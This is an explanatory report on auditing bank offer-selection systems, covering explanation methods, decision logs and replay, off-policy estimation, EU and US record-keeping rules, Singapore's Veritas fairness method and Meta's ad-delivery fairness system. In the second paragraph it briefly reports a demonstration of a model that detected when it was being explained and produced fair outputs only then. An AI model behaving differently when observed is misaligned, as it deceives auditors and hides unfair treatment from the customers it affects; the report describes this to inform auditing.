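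Later work suggests a milder effect, at least on rankings. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a model's income predictions for 120 people with age in its original form and in six grouped forms. Most people's SHAP value for age changed by more than random noise could explain, and the predicted class flipped for fewer than 6% of them, but the order of the inputs hardly changed. LIME's values changed by more than its own noise in only two of the six forms, mainly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from run to run. Neither study used bank data, so a bank would have to repeat the test on its own models.

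This sensitivity matters most when someone wants a particular answer. Hwang, Bell and colleagues showed that a company could choose groupings that conceal the influence of a protected characteristic while leaving predictions almost unchanged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an earlier demonstration in which a model detected when it was being explained and produced fair outputs only then. An auditor cannot detect either trick from a finished SHAP chart alone. She needs the model, the data as the system received them, and the ability to run the explanation herself.

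Counterfactuals can also mislead people who act on them. A refused applicant who learns that an income 200 euros higher would have got her the loan will assume that 400 euros more would also have worked, and that the same advice applies to a similar colleague. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that both assumptions can be false for a complex model. For example, the model's score may rise and then fall as income grows. In Pratama and Tseng's model, changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted default probability by almost 8 percentage points on average, so a counterfactual close to the cut-off could stop being true within days. A bank could guard against these problems by also testing larger changes and stating only those that still lead to approval.

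### Do explanations help customers?

A stable and faithful explanation must also be useful to the person reading it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the FCA, reports a randomised experiment with 8,860 British adults. Each participant judged five algorithm-assisted decisions on imaginary credit applications and earned money for right answers. One application was correctly approved and one correctly refused. In the other three, the algorithm had wrongly refused the applicant because it used a false record of debt collection, relied too heavily on one input, or failed to consider a relevant one, such as an income of £280,000.

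Everybody saw the applicant's profile, but the researchers gave four groups different explanations. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, with their sources and the averages of past applicants. Another saw only the inputs it had used, with their importance and direction, much as SHAP might present them. A third saw a mixture of the two, and a fourth saw the mixture plus the exact rule. The table gives the percentage who judged correctly:

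| | All available data | Inputs used | Mixture | Mixture and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| False data | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Too much weight on one input | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Relevant input ignored | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |

Details about the algorithm's logic helped people slightly when the data was false but hurt them, sometimes badly, when the logic was wrong. The details also made people more confident. In the group that saw all available data, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76 to 78% in the groups that did worse. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the logic check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense.

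The experiment has some weaknesses. Three of the four refusals were wrong, presumably a much higher share than at a real lender, so the test favoured suspicious participants. For the two errors of logic, a decision counted as wrong if it differed from the researchers' own prediction of who would miss a payment. Every group also received an explanation, so the results cannot show whether giving one is better than giving none. But the gap between confidence and performance is a serious warning for any bank that judges its explanations by asking customers whether they liked them.

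The same thing could happen with an offer. A customer who reads that her overdraft use and car costs led to the loan banner can confirm that she has both an overdraft and a car, and may then never ask whether a loan is good for her. This is a guess, because Belton and colleagues tested credit decisions, but a British bank could check it at fairly low cost. The Consumer Duty already requires firms to test important communications where appropriate. The test should measure what customers choose, for instance whether those who would be better off with the savings account notice this.

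Research on people's preferences is less encouraging for counterfactuals, which many researchers favour. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared explanations for loan applications and targeted advertising. Consumers generally liked counterfactuals less than lists of important inputs, though they were less averse to counterfactuals after a negative decision. This makes sense, since someone refused a loan wants to know how to get it, while someone looking at an advertisement has nothing to reverse. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a smaller loan study, counterfactuals also reduced people's understanding of the information on the screen.

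Customers may also misread an accurate figure. In a separate FCA experiment, many people assumed that a loan with a lower annual percentage rate costs less in total. A 10,000 euro loan at 7% over two years costs about 745 euros in interest, while one at 6% over five years costs about 1,600 euros. A bank that explains a personalised offer with "we found you a lower rate" would invite this mistake.

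Bank staff may have reasons to avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan had participants act as lenders, using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, even at a cost to profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics. A marketing manager with a sales target has a similar incentive, so a bank should probably make reviewing the explanation a compulsory part of approving an offer model.

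## What must be recorded so that an auditor can reconstruct an offer?

A review before launch shows how an offer-selection system tends to behave, but an auditor usually comes months later and asks about a single offer. The auditor may want to know what a customer saw on 12 November and why, which version of the system chose the offer, who had approved that version, and whether the customer had agreed to the profiling. The bank can answer only from its records, and it has to make most of them when it shows the offer.

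An explanation computed in March from a newer balance and refitted models may not describe the offer the customer saw in November. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that trade securities, concludes that an auditor should treat a system's explanation as a claim to test. The bank needs to keep records that the auditor can use to test it.

According to the survey, reconstructing a trade requires time-stamped inputs, the system's reasoning, a link from the order to the intention behind it, the model's version and settings, and a note of any human intervention. The most complete of the studies it reviewed recorded only three of these five. Researchers often stored the system's written explanation of its reasons, but seldom who approved the trade or the information needed to rerun it.

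Banks have the added problem that they store the pieces in different places. In the earlier example, the modelling software would hold the 8%, a rule engine would hold the removal of the credit card, and the 400 euros might be in a finance department's spreadsheet. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, looked at more than 25 logging formats and found none that covered models, rules, links between systems and approvals together. He proposes a single record with a single identifier for each decision, which is a sound idea, though it is one independent researcher's design and not a standard.

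### One entry in the log

For the customer who saw the loan, a usable entry in the decision log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and decision number | 12 November 2026, 08:14:07 UTC; decision 48,211,907 |
| Customer | Pseudonym C-7731 |
| Consent status | Agreed to marketing analysis on 3 March 2026, form version 4; no objection since |
| Data snapshot | The input values as the models received them, including overdraft use, car costs and two visits to the loan page |
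| Model versions | Loan model 12, savings model 7 |
| Rule version | Rule set 58, approved on 20 October 2026 |
| Candidate offers | Loan, savings account, credit card |
| Exclusions | Credit card, because she already has one |
| Scores with and without the offer | Loan 8% and 7%; savings account 12% and 9% |
| Ranking weights | Margins of €400 and €50; no campaign multiplier |
| Probability of showing each offer | Loan 0.95, savings account 0.05 |
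| Message shown | Banner text 231, "Recommended for you", app home page |
| Human override | None |
| Response | Opened the banner; no application within 30 days |

An auditor can check this offer with a pocket calculator: the loan comes out at 4.00 euros and the savings account at 1.50.

Banks are most likely to leave out the fields about offers the customer did not see. Solozobov's format has ten compulsory fields, but in its lightest version a record could satisfy them by noting that the system showed a loan banner at 08:14 without human intervention. The record would not have to include inputs, margins or any mention of the savings account. The format also has no dedicated field for consent or the probability of showing each offer, so a bank that adopted it would have to add both.

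The customer's response arrives after the rest of the entry has been recorded. Because nobody may alter old entries, the system stores the response as a new record that refers to the old one. Solozobov links each record to the one before it with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a record's contents. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The chain exposes later tampering, but it cannot expose a value that was wrong when somebody entered it.

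### Running the decision again

An auditor can also replay the decision by running the stored versions of the models and rules on the stored inputs and comparing the results with the log. For this customer, the auditor would load loan model 12 and savings model 7, run them on the snapshot, apply rule set 58, and check that the four probabilities, the exclusion and the banner match the log.

The auditor should compare every step, not only the banner. If the replay gave 7.3% instead of 7% for borrowing without the offer, the loan would be worth 2.80 euros and still rank first, so checking only the final offer would miss the discrepancy.

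To reconstruct an offer, an auditor also needs to be able to reproduce any random choices behind it. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose news stories for the MSN home page partly at random. The system seeded its random number generator with each decision's key, so a replay drew the same number and picked the same story.

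Replay most often fails because somebody rebuilds the inputs later. Suppose the customer paid a garage bill at 07:50 and the payment reached the bank's database at 09:30. The models did not have this payment at 08:14, but an analyst who later queries the database for all payments made before 08:14 will find it. *USDB* (2026), which describes the storage behind ByteDance's recommendation systems, makes the same point about users' clicks and views. Filtering by when events happened does not exclude those that arrived late, so the system also has to mark which records the model had received.

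The usual solution is to save a copy of the inputs when the system makes its choice. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) explains that platforms that feed a user's long history into each recommendation then store much the same history repeatedly. ByteDance instead saves only the most recent actions and some timestamps, and rebuilds the rest from an archive. A bank has less reason to do this. At eight bytes each, daily copies of the 162 fields in the Lower Saxony loan score for a million customers would take about 1.3 gigabytes a day, or under 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop.

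Inputs can also differ because separate teams write the code for live scoring and historical analysis. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering, avoids this by defining each of its 29 inputs once, translating that definition automatically for live and historical use, and testing that the results agree. In a bank, a single definition would settle whether "average balance over 90 days" includes today in both uses.

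When a model updates itself, the version that made an offer may no longer exist by the time of an audit. MSN's system put a new model into use every five minutes, or 288 a day. It stored each version under its own number, recorded which version made each decision, and kept the order in which the model had learned from events. A bank that refits its offer models weekly stores only 52 versions of each a year, but it has to keep each version for as long as it keeps the log entries that refer to it.

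If a supplier runs the model, the bank may not have any version to store. The supplier can replace the model overnight, and a fixed random seed does not guarantee that a remote service will give the same output again. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of older language models on invented compliance and data-handling cases. One hosted model made the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of the data-handling cases, but looked things up in the same order on only 26%.

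If a system gives its usual answer nine times in ten, three replays will all give that answer about 73% of the time, and eight replays only about 43%. An auditor who reports that a decision "replayed successfully" should therefore say how many times she ran it.

Khatchadourian's own logs had gaps that could easily occur in a bank's logs too. They recorded one setting as zero for a supplier's models when the request had not included that setting. When an answer was unreadable, the software filled in a default decision without marking it as a default. Where decisions changed between runs, the software had rewritten the logs and left the lookup results blank, so evidence was missing from the cases where an auditor would need it most.

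A successful replay proves that the system would make the same offer again, but not that its inputs were correct. Suppose finance had approved a loan margin of 140 euros and somebody typed 400. The replay would still match, although with the correct margin the loan would have been worth 1.40 euros and the savings account would have ranked first.

### Why the log needs the odds

Recording the probability of showing each offer lets an auditor estimate what would have happened under a different policy without trying that policy on customers. The probability does little to explain why a particular customer saw a particular banner.

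Suppose the system picks at random between the two remaining offers one time in ten, and otherwise shows the offer that ranks first. For customers like her, the loan then appears with probability 0.95 and the savings account with probability 0.05. The auditor wants to know how many of them would have opened a savings account if the bank had shown it to everyone. Agarwal and colleagues use the inverse-propensity estimator for such questions:

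estimated response rate = (1/N) × Σ [ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} × rₜ ÷ pₜ ]

Here *N* is the number of logged decisions, *xₜ* is the information the system had about customer *t*, *aₜ* is the offer she saw, *pₜ* is the logged probability of showing it, and *rₜ* is 1 if she took it and 0 if not. The policy being tested is *π*, and the term in curly brackets is 1 if that policy would have shown her the same offer and 0 otherwise. "Propensity" here means the chance of being shown an offer, not the chance of taking it.

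Of 10,000 such customers, about 500 see the savings account, and at a 12% response rate 60 of them open one. Each response counts 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times, because it also represents 19 customers who saw the loan. The estimated response rate is 60 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 12%, which is correct.

The auditor needs the weights because odds usually differ between customers. If they were all the same, dividing 60 by 500 would be enough. Suppose the bank has another 10,000 customers for whom the savings account ranks first, so that 9,500 of them see it and 20% of those open one. In total, 1,960 of the 10,000 customers who saw the account opened one, or 19.6%. If all 20,000 had seen it, the rate would have been 16%. The simple average is too high because the system mostly showed the account to customers who were more likely to open one. With the weights, the estimate is (60 × 20 + 1,900 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 20,000, which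 is 16%.

The resulting estimate is uncertain. In the first group, one extra savings customer moves it by 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be 9% or 15%. If all 10,000 had seen the savings account, the margin would be about 0.6 points. To reach that precision with odds of 0.05, the bank would need about 226,000 customers. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that the variance grows in proportion to 1 divided by the odds. At odds of 0.01, each response would count 100 times and the margin would be nearly 7 points.

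The method fails when the odds are zero. If the system always shows these customers the loan, the log contains no savings responses to count, so the estimate is 0% however large the log is.

*Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) summarises ways to reduce the uncertainty. One is to cap the weights. A cap of 10 halves the margin of error, but it also lowers the estimate to 6%, half the true figure. A better way is the doubly robust method, which starts from a model's predictions for all customers and uses the weighted responses only to correct the model's errors.

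Each recorded probability also has to belong to the offer recorded with it. Staff sometimes override the system, as MSN's editors did when they locked a story in place. Many systems then log the story that appeared with the probability of the one it replaced. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error in 10% of the MSN records, the performance estimated in training was off by a factor of three. With correct data, it was always within 5%. A bank whose advisers can change the offer on their screens should log the system's choice and the adviser's choice separately.

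By the bank's own formula, each savings banner shown at random in place of a loan banner loses 2.50 euros, so doing this with probability 0.05 over a million decisions costs about 125,000 euros. In return, the bank can use its log to test any alternative ranking, including one that leaves out the margin. The estimator also works for outcomes other than sales, such as missed payments, which may matter more to a supervisor.

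### What the law requires

No law requires a bank to keep all the records in the table above for an ordinary loan banner. The GDPR comes closest, because a bank that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the customer gave it. Other duties depend on the product and the system's purpose.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists specific fields only for one type of biometric system, so a bank with a credit-scoring model has to work out its own. An international and a European technical standard should eventually help, but neither was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

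Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Under Article 19, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months is short for a credit decision, given that the Austrian phone-contract dispute lasted more than five years.

In an offer-selection system, the Act's logging duties might apply to the preliminary credit check from December 2027, but not to any later steps. A bank that logged only what the Act requires could prove why a customer passed the check, but not why she was shown the loan.

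The rules for investments are older and stricter. FINOS's *Regulatory Compliance and Oversight*, a guide from a foundation for open-source software in finance, notes that they apply to AI output, including recommendations, as they do to human work. In the EU, firms must keep electronic communications about client orders for five years, or seven if the supervisor asks, in addition to the suitability records. In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep business communications for three years and the customer information behind a recommendation for six. Since 2023, brokers may store records in an ordinary editable system if its audit trail lets them recreate anything changed or deleted.

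So if a bank's app tells a customer "customers like you bought this fund", the bank has to keep the message for years. None of these rules clearly requires it to keep the scores of the twenty funds the model ranked lower. The United States record rules for prescreened credit offers have a similar gap.

When a supplier runs the system, the bank also needs the right to inspect it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to financial firms since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, a third party it appoints and the supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. They may copy documents that are critical to the supplier's operations. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other clients, the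 parties can agree on another form of assurance.

Few banks could send auditors to every supplier. Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, which reproduces a technical standard under DORA, lists audits by the bank's own staff or an appointed third party and, where appropriate, pooled audits. A question submitted to the EU supervisors and published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, describes the word "unrestricted" as "very troublesome" because it seems to conflict with a strict national law on communication services.

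DORA's audit clause may not help much with offers, because a bank that can run without loan banners for a week may well decide that the software behind them is neither critical nor important. Even with a right to inspect the supplier, an auditor cannot examine a model that the supplier has deleted. The bank's contract should therefore require the supplier to number its model versions, announce changes, keep old versions for as long as the bank keeps its log, and hand over the inputs and scores for each decision.

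### Keeping enough without keeping everything

A complete log is also a detailed record of a customer's finances. The GDPR requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. The data protection authority in Lower Saxony objected to this kind of collection. Storing 162 fields about a customer at every login, for five years, makes the privacy problem worse, even if the bank does it to prove that it behaved well.

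Solozobov suggests storing hashes of personal values instead of the values themselves. An auditor who obtains the original data elsewhere can then confirm that nobody has changed it. But Khatchadourian notes that a hash can show that a value changed without revealing what it was, so an auditor cannot replay a decision from hashes alone. Plain hashes are also weak protection. A balance between zero and 100,000 euros has about ten million possible values in cents, and a computer can hash all of them in seconds and look for a match.

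Encryption with a separate key for each customer works better. When the bank has to erase a customer's data, it deletes her key. The encrypted entry becomes unreadable but stays in place, so the hash chain remains intact. The bank can then no longer replay her offers, which is an intended result of erasure.

The bank's duty to delete the key depends on why it kept the log. A customer who objects to direct marketing can generally have the data used for it erased, unless the bank needs them to meet a legal obligation or to deal with legal claims. The bank clearly has a legal obligation to keep a suitability record. For a loan banner, it would have to argue that a claim is possible, and that argument weakens over time. Erasure can also hurt the customer, who may need the same entry to prove that the bank kept prompting her to borrow while she was in difficulty. The bank should tell her this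 before it deletes anything.

A sensible compromise is for the bank to keep full entries for credit and investment offers until the time limit for complaints has passed. For other offers, it would keep full entries for a random sample and short records for the rest. Using fewer inputs would save more storage, because a model with 15 inputs needs a snapshot less than a tenth the size of one with 162.

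### What auditors check

No bank seems to have published an audit of its offer-selection system, and researchers have paid little attention to the subject. Only two of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* dealt with audit, incident review or examination by supervisors. However, the tests an auditor needs to run can be worked out from what the log records.

An internal auditor would compare the banners that the app delivered with the log entries to find offers that bypassed the log. She would also trace log entries back to the consent, the approval of the rule set and finance's approval of the margins. She would then check whether any customers who had objected to marketing were scored after the date of their objection, since each such score would be a breach.

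Next, the auditor would replay a random sample of offers. If she replays 300 and all match, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all offers would fail. Since replay is automatic, she could also run it on every offer from one day, which would be more likely to find a fault that affects only a few customers. Last, she would compare what the bank told customers with the log. If an adviser wrote to a customer that the loan was shown "because you looked at our loans", the log entry should include those page visits, and a replay without them should produce a different offer.

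MSN's engineers used replay in much this way, but to find faults rather than to audit. They looked for the point where the replay departed from the live run and discovered that the system had dropped data. They also traced one poor model to an error in the learning software, which had reset the range of values the model could predict.

External auditors ask narrower questions, since a data protection authority checks consent and a conduct supervisor checks outcomes. They can also meet resistance, as the lawsuits by four banks in Lower Saxony showed. An auditor can use policies and slides to check whether the bank has a procedure, but she needs the recorded entries to check whether the bank followed it for one customer at 08:14.

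## How is personalised marketing tested for unfair treatment?

An auditor could replay every offer in a bank's log, find that each one matches the record, and still miss that women see a cheap loan a third less often than men. Such differences appear only when someone sorts the entries by sex, age, ethnicity or another characteristic and compares the groups.

Lenders have made such comparisons for decades, but people who apply for a loan usually want to be approved, whereas a marketing offer can help or harm the person who receives it. A cheap mortgage helps someone about to buy a home, while expensive credit can ruin someone short of money. If men see an offer more often than women, the bank may be neglecting the women or exploiting the men, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the offer affects the people who accept it.

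### One gap, two meanings

Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers in each of two groups, A and B. Its system shows a loan to 1,200 people in group A (12%) and 800 in group B (8%).

The simplest measure is the selection-rate ratio, which divides one group's rate by the other's. Here it is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Since 1978, American employment regulators have treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, and testers in other fields often use the same rule of thumb. To reach 0.8, the bank would have to show the loan to 160 more people in group B.

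A gap of four points is almost certainly not chance in groups this large, but it easily could be in two groups of 100, where 12 people in one and 8 in the other saw the loan. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) builds statistical tests that allow for this uncertainty, so that a lender doesn't mistake noise for discrimination or discrimination for noise.

Members of group A are 1.5 times as likely to see the banner, which disadvantages group B if the loan is cheap and group A if it is costly. A careless test can miss the harm to group A. Many fairness tools require the user to specify the "favourable" outcome, which for a costly loan is *not* seeing the banner. This happens to 88% of group A and 92% of group B, a ratio of 0.96, well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. For a burden, the bank should compare the rates at which people receive it.

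### Who would benefit, and who would be harmed

A gap in selection rates may have a good reason. Equal opportunity, a second measure, looks only at the customers for whom the offer would be right and asks what share of them see it. For a cheap loan, these might be people who could repay it and who now pay more for the same debt elsewhere:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
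| See the loan | 1,200 | 800 |
| Would benefit from it | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Would benefit and see it | 900 | 600 |
| Share of those who would benefit who see it | 30% | 30% |

With these figures, the system treats the two groups alike, even though the selection-rate ratio is still 0.67. If 3,000 people in group B would also benefit, the share falls to 20% and the gap is much harder to defend.

The two measures can also conflict. Suppose the bank showed the loan to 1,000 people in each group and, as before, three-quarters of those shown it would benefit. The selection rates would be equal, but the loan would reach 25% of the people in group A who would benefit and 37.5% of those in group B. As long as the groups differ in how many people the loan would help, the bank has to choose which measure to equalise.

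For a costly loan, the bank should compare how often the banner reaches the customers in each group whom the loan would harm. If it reaches 30% of customers in financial difficulty in group A and 10% of those in group B, group A is worse off. Raising group B to 30% would make the rates equal but harm more people, so a fairness test cannot replace a check on whether anyone should see the offer.

Calibration, the third common measure, is how closely predictions match outcomes in each group. If the model gives 1,000 people in each group a score of 8%, about 80 in each should borrow when they see the offer. If 80 in group A and 110 in group B borrow, the model underestimates borrowing in group B.

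Errors of this kind can change which product a customer is offered. In the earlier example, an error of less than one percentage point in the uplift put the savings account ahead of the loan. A system that made this error only for group B would show the two groups different products for no good reason.

Checking an uplift model's calibration is expensive because the bank needs a large enough trial in every group, including small minorities.

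Equal opportunity is harder to test when the bank wants to know whom an offer would persuade. The bank cannot observe any one customer's uplift, the difference the offer makes to what that customer does, so it does not know which customers to include in the calculation. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) uses surrogates, which are estimated labels for what each customer would have done. The fairness result then depends on these estimates, and if they are less accurate for one group, the test may miss the unfairness it is meant to detect.

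### Singapore's marketing case study

Singapore has probably gone furthest in turning such measures into a procedure for bank marketing. In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) released principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018). Under the four fairness principles, firms should not systematically disadvantage people through data-driven decisions unless they can justify it, and they should justify using personal attributes as inputs. They should also regularly review their data and models for accuracy and unintentional bias, and their decisions to see whether the models behave as intended.

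The principles do not define what counts as systematic disadvantage. MAS therefore convened Veritas, a consortium of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms, to work out how to apply the principles. In January 2021 it published a method for assessing fairness, with case studies on credit scoring and customer marketing.

The method has five parts, as Li (2021), in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, sets out for MAS:

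- A: describe the system's objectives and context
- B: examine the data and models for unintended bias
- C: measure disadvantage
- D: justify the use of personal attributes
- E: examine how the firm monitors the system

The people responsible for the system answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor judges the answers. The method does not prescribe a fairness measure because each measure implies an ethical position, according to *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (2021) by Lachlan McCalman of the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that helped to write the method. The system's owners must therefore state what they think is fair and prove that the system achieves it. To do this, they list the harms and benefits that the system may cause and estimate how these fall on different groups.

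The Gradient Institute, HSBC and a laboratory of the insurer IAG applied the method to a marketing campaign for personal loans. They started from the principle that if marketing causes someone to take a product she would not otherwise have taken, the marketing system bears some responsibility for how the product affects her. Among other things, they measured how much the campaign raised the default rate above that of "walk in" customers, who borrow without a prompt, overall and for groups at particular risk.

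This measure suits the problem better than counting banners, because a bank could show the loan equally often to both income groups and still do far more damage to one of them. In the earlier British example, there were 100 extra loans and 25 extra borrowers in arrears. Suppose 40 of those loans went to customers on low incomes and 18 of those customers fell into arrears, while the other 60 loans produced 7 cases. The arrears rates would be 45% and about 12%.

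The case study is seriously limited because its data is invented. The team did this because a fairness assessment discloses a system's aims, performance and customers, which banks want to keep confidential. The banks assessed their own similar systems internally, but the public case shows only that the method can work, not whether any bank's marketing is fair. *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, a law-firm note by Jamieson and Lai from March 2021, adds that the method is not binding.

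Letting a bank choose its own measure also creates a risk that it will choose a flattering one. McCalman separates the question of whether the system meets its stated aim, which an assessor can check, from the question of whether the aim is a good one, which outsiders can debate if the bank shares that part of the assessment. This approach is good as long as the bank does so, but sharing is voluntary.

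McCalman also points out that most measures count every harm as equal, though losing a credit card hurts a customer in temporary hardship far more than a wealthy one. Because a large bank may run hundreds of models, the method lets it assess those it rates as low-risk, which may include marketing models, in less detail.

Veritas continued in 2022, when United Overseas Bank and others assessed customer marketing for ethics and accountability, while HSBC and Standard Chartered worked on transparency (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led Industry Consortium Publishes Assessment Methodologies*, 2022). AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit*, free software that automates the tests, includes a worked example for an uplift model that picks customers for a loan sales call. Its credit-scoring example sets the fairness threshold at 80, presumably based on the four-fifths rule again.

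### When the platform chooses the audience

All of this assumes that the bank decides who sees the offer. When it advertises on social media, it chooses only who is eligible to see the advertisement, and the platform decides which of those people see it.

On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook, each chance to show an advertisement starts an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

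total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a bank bids 10 euros for a loan advertisement with a quality score of 0.10, and Meta predicts a 3% chance that one man will click and a 2% chance that one woman will. The advertisement is worth 0.40 for him and 0.30 for her. If a rival advertisement is worth 0.35 for both, he sees the loan and she doesn't, even though the bank targeted men and women equally. The bank's own system can produce the same skew, since it also ranks offers by predicted response.

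Researchers tested whether advertising platforms skew who sees an advertisement, and showed that they do. They ran advertisements in pairs with the same target audience and budget, so that any difference in who saw them must have come from the platform. Imana and colleagues credit the method to Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues. In that team's best-known test, from 2019, advertisements for lumber jobs reached a 90% male audience, while advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an 85% female one. Later studies found skews in job and education advertising that may break anti-discrimination law.

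The United States Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements in June 2022 and settled within a week. According to the department's summary of the settlement, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and dropped a tool that found audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also built the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids while an advertisement runs so that the people who see it more closely resemble those eligible to see it.

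Variance here means half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the views. If groups A and B from the earlier example were equally eligible and the loan got 1,200 views from A and 800 from B, their shares of the views would be 60% and 40%:

variance = ½ × (|50% − 60%| + |50% − 40%|) = 10%

Meta must keep the variance to 10% or less for most housing advertisements, and to 5% or less for a smaller share. The gap that failed the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.67, would therefore just pass the 10% limit. The 5% limit allows views to split 55 to 45, a ratio of 0.82.

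The consultancy Guidehouse checks the results, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. For housing advertisements with at least 300 views, it found:

| Variance limit | Share of advertisements that must meet it | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
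| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, but the targets have gaps. They are based on views rather than people, so Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and report no variance. They also give equal weight to small and large advertisements. Imana and colleagues found that, among about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could leave most views out of the system and still meet the 81% target for race among larger advertisements, though nothing suggests that it does so.

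Imana and colleagues also tested the system from outside. They built audiences balanced by race and sex from North Carolina voter records and ran 36 pairs of advertisements, declaring one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 of the relevant tests, the variance by race exceeded 10% without the system and stayed below 10% with it. With the system on, advertisements reached about 10% fewer people, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six tests with a hair-care advertisement that normally skews towards Black women, both groups being compared saw it less. Splitting the budget equally between demographic groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost.

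The result for credit advertisements matters most to banks. Meta voluntarily extended the system to credit and employment advertisements but published no targets for them. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-care advertisement as housing, Black users made up 43–44% of its audience. When they declared it as credit or employment, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the system. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, but a bank would be unwise to assume that the platform has corrected any skew in the bank's loan campaign.

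Meta does not tell advertisers how it has adjusted their bids or report the race of the people who saw an advertisement. A bank's decision log therefore ends with the audience it uploaded, and the bank cannot explain why one eligible person saw the loan advertisement and another did not.

The court's oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. There seems to be no public account of whether Meta has kept the system running since then or how well it works for credit.

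### Testing without data on ethnicity or health

A bank usually knows its customers' age and sex, so it can test for unfair treatment by either, but it rarely knows their ethnicity. American lenders are generally not allowed to ask for it, except for mortgages and some self-tests, so they have long estimated it.

The usual American method, which Meta also uses, is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines a surname with a place of residence:

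P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, leaving other groups aside. A postcode contains 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 5 of every 100,000 white Americans. The products are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the probability that a person with this surname in this postcode is Black is 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability is at least 50%. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this threshold but considered 50% reasonable.

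Such guesses are often wrong about individuals, and the errors do not cancel out across a group. In the earlier loan example, 12% of group A and 8% of group B saw the loan. If the method mislabels a quarter of each group at random, the rate becomes 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11% for people labelled A and 9% for those labelled B. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, and the bank passes a test that it should have failed.

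The errors can also exaggerate a gap, because the offer-selection system may use the neighbourhood too. Suppose half of group B live in areas where most residents are also in B, and 6% of them see the loan. The other half live elsewhere, and 10% of them see it. If the method recognises only the first half and labels everyone else as A, the measured rates are 6% for B and about 11.3% for A, and the ratio drops to 0.53. A bank that uses proxies should at least rerun the test with several thresholds and report the range.

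Unfair treatment based on health is even harder to test for. Surnames don't indicate illness, and a bank's best evidence is its customers' payments to pharmacies and clinics, which are the records customers would least expect it to search.

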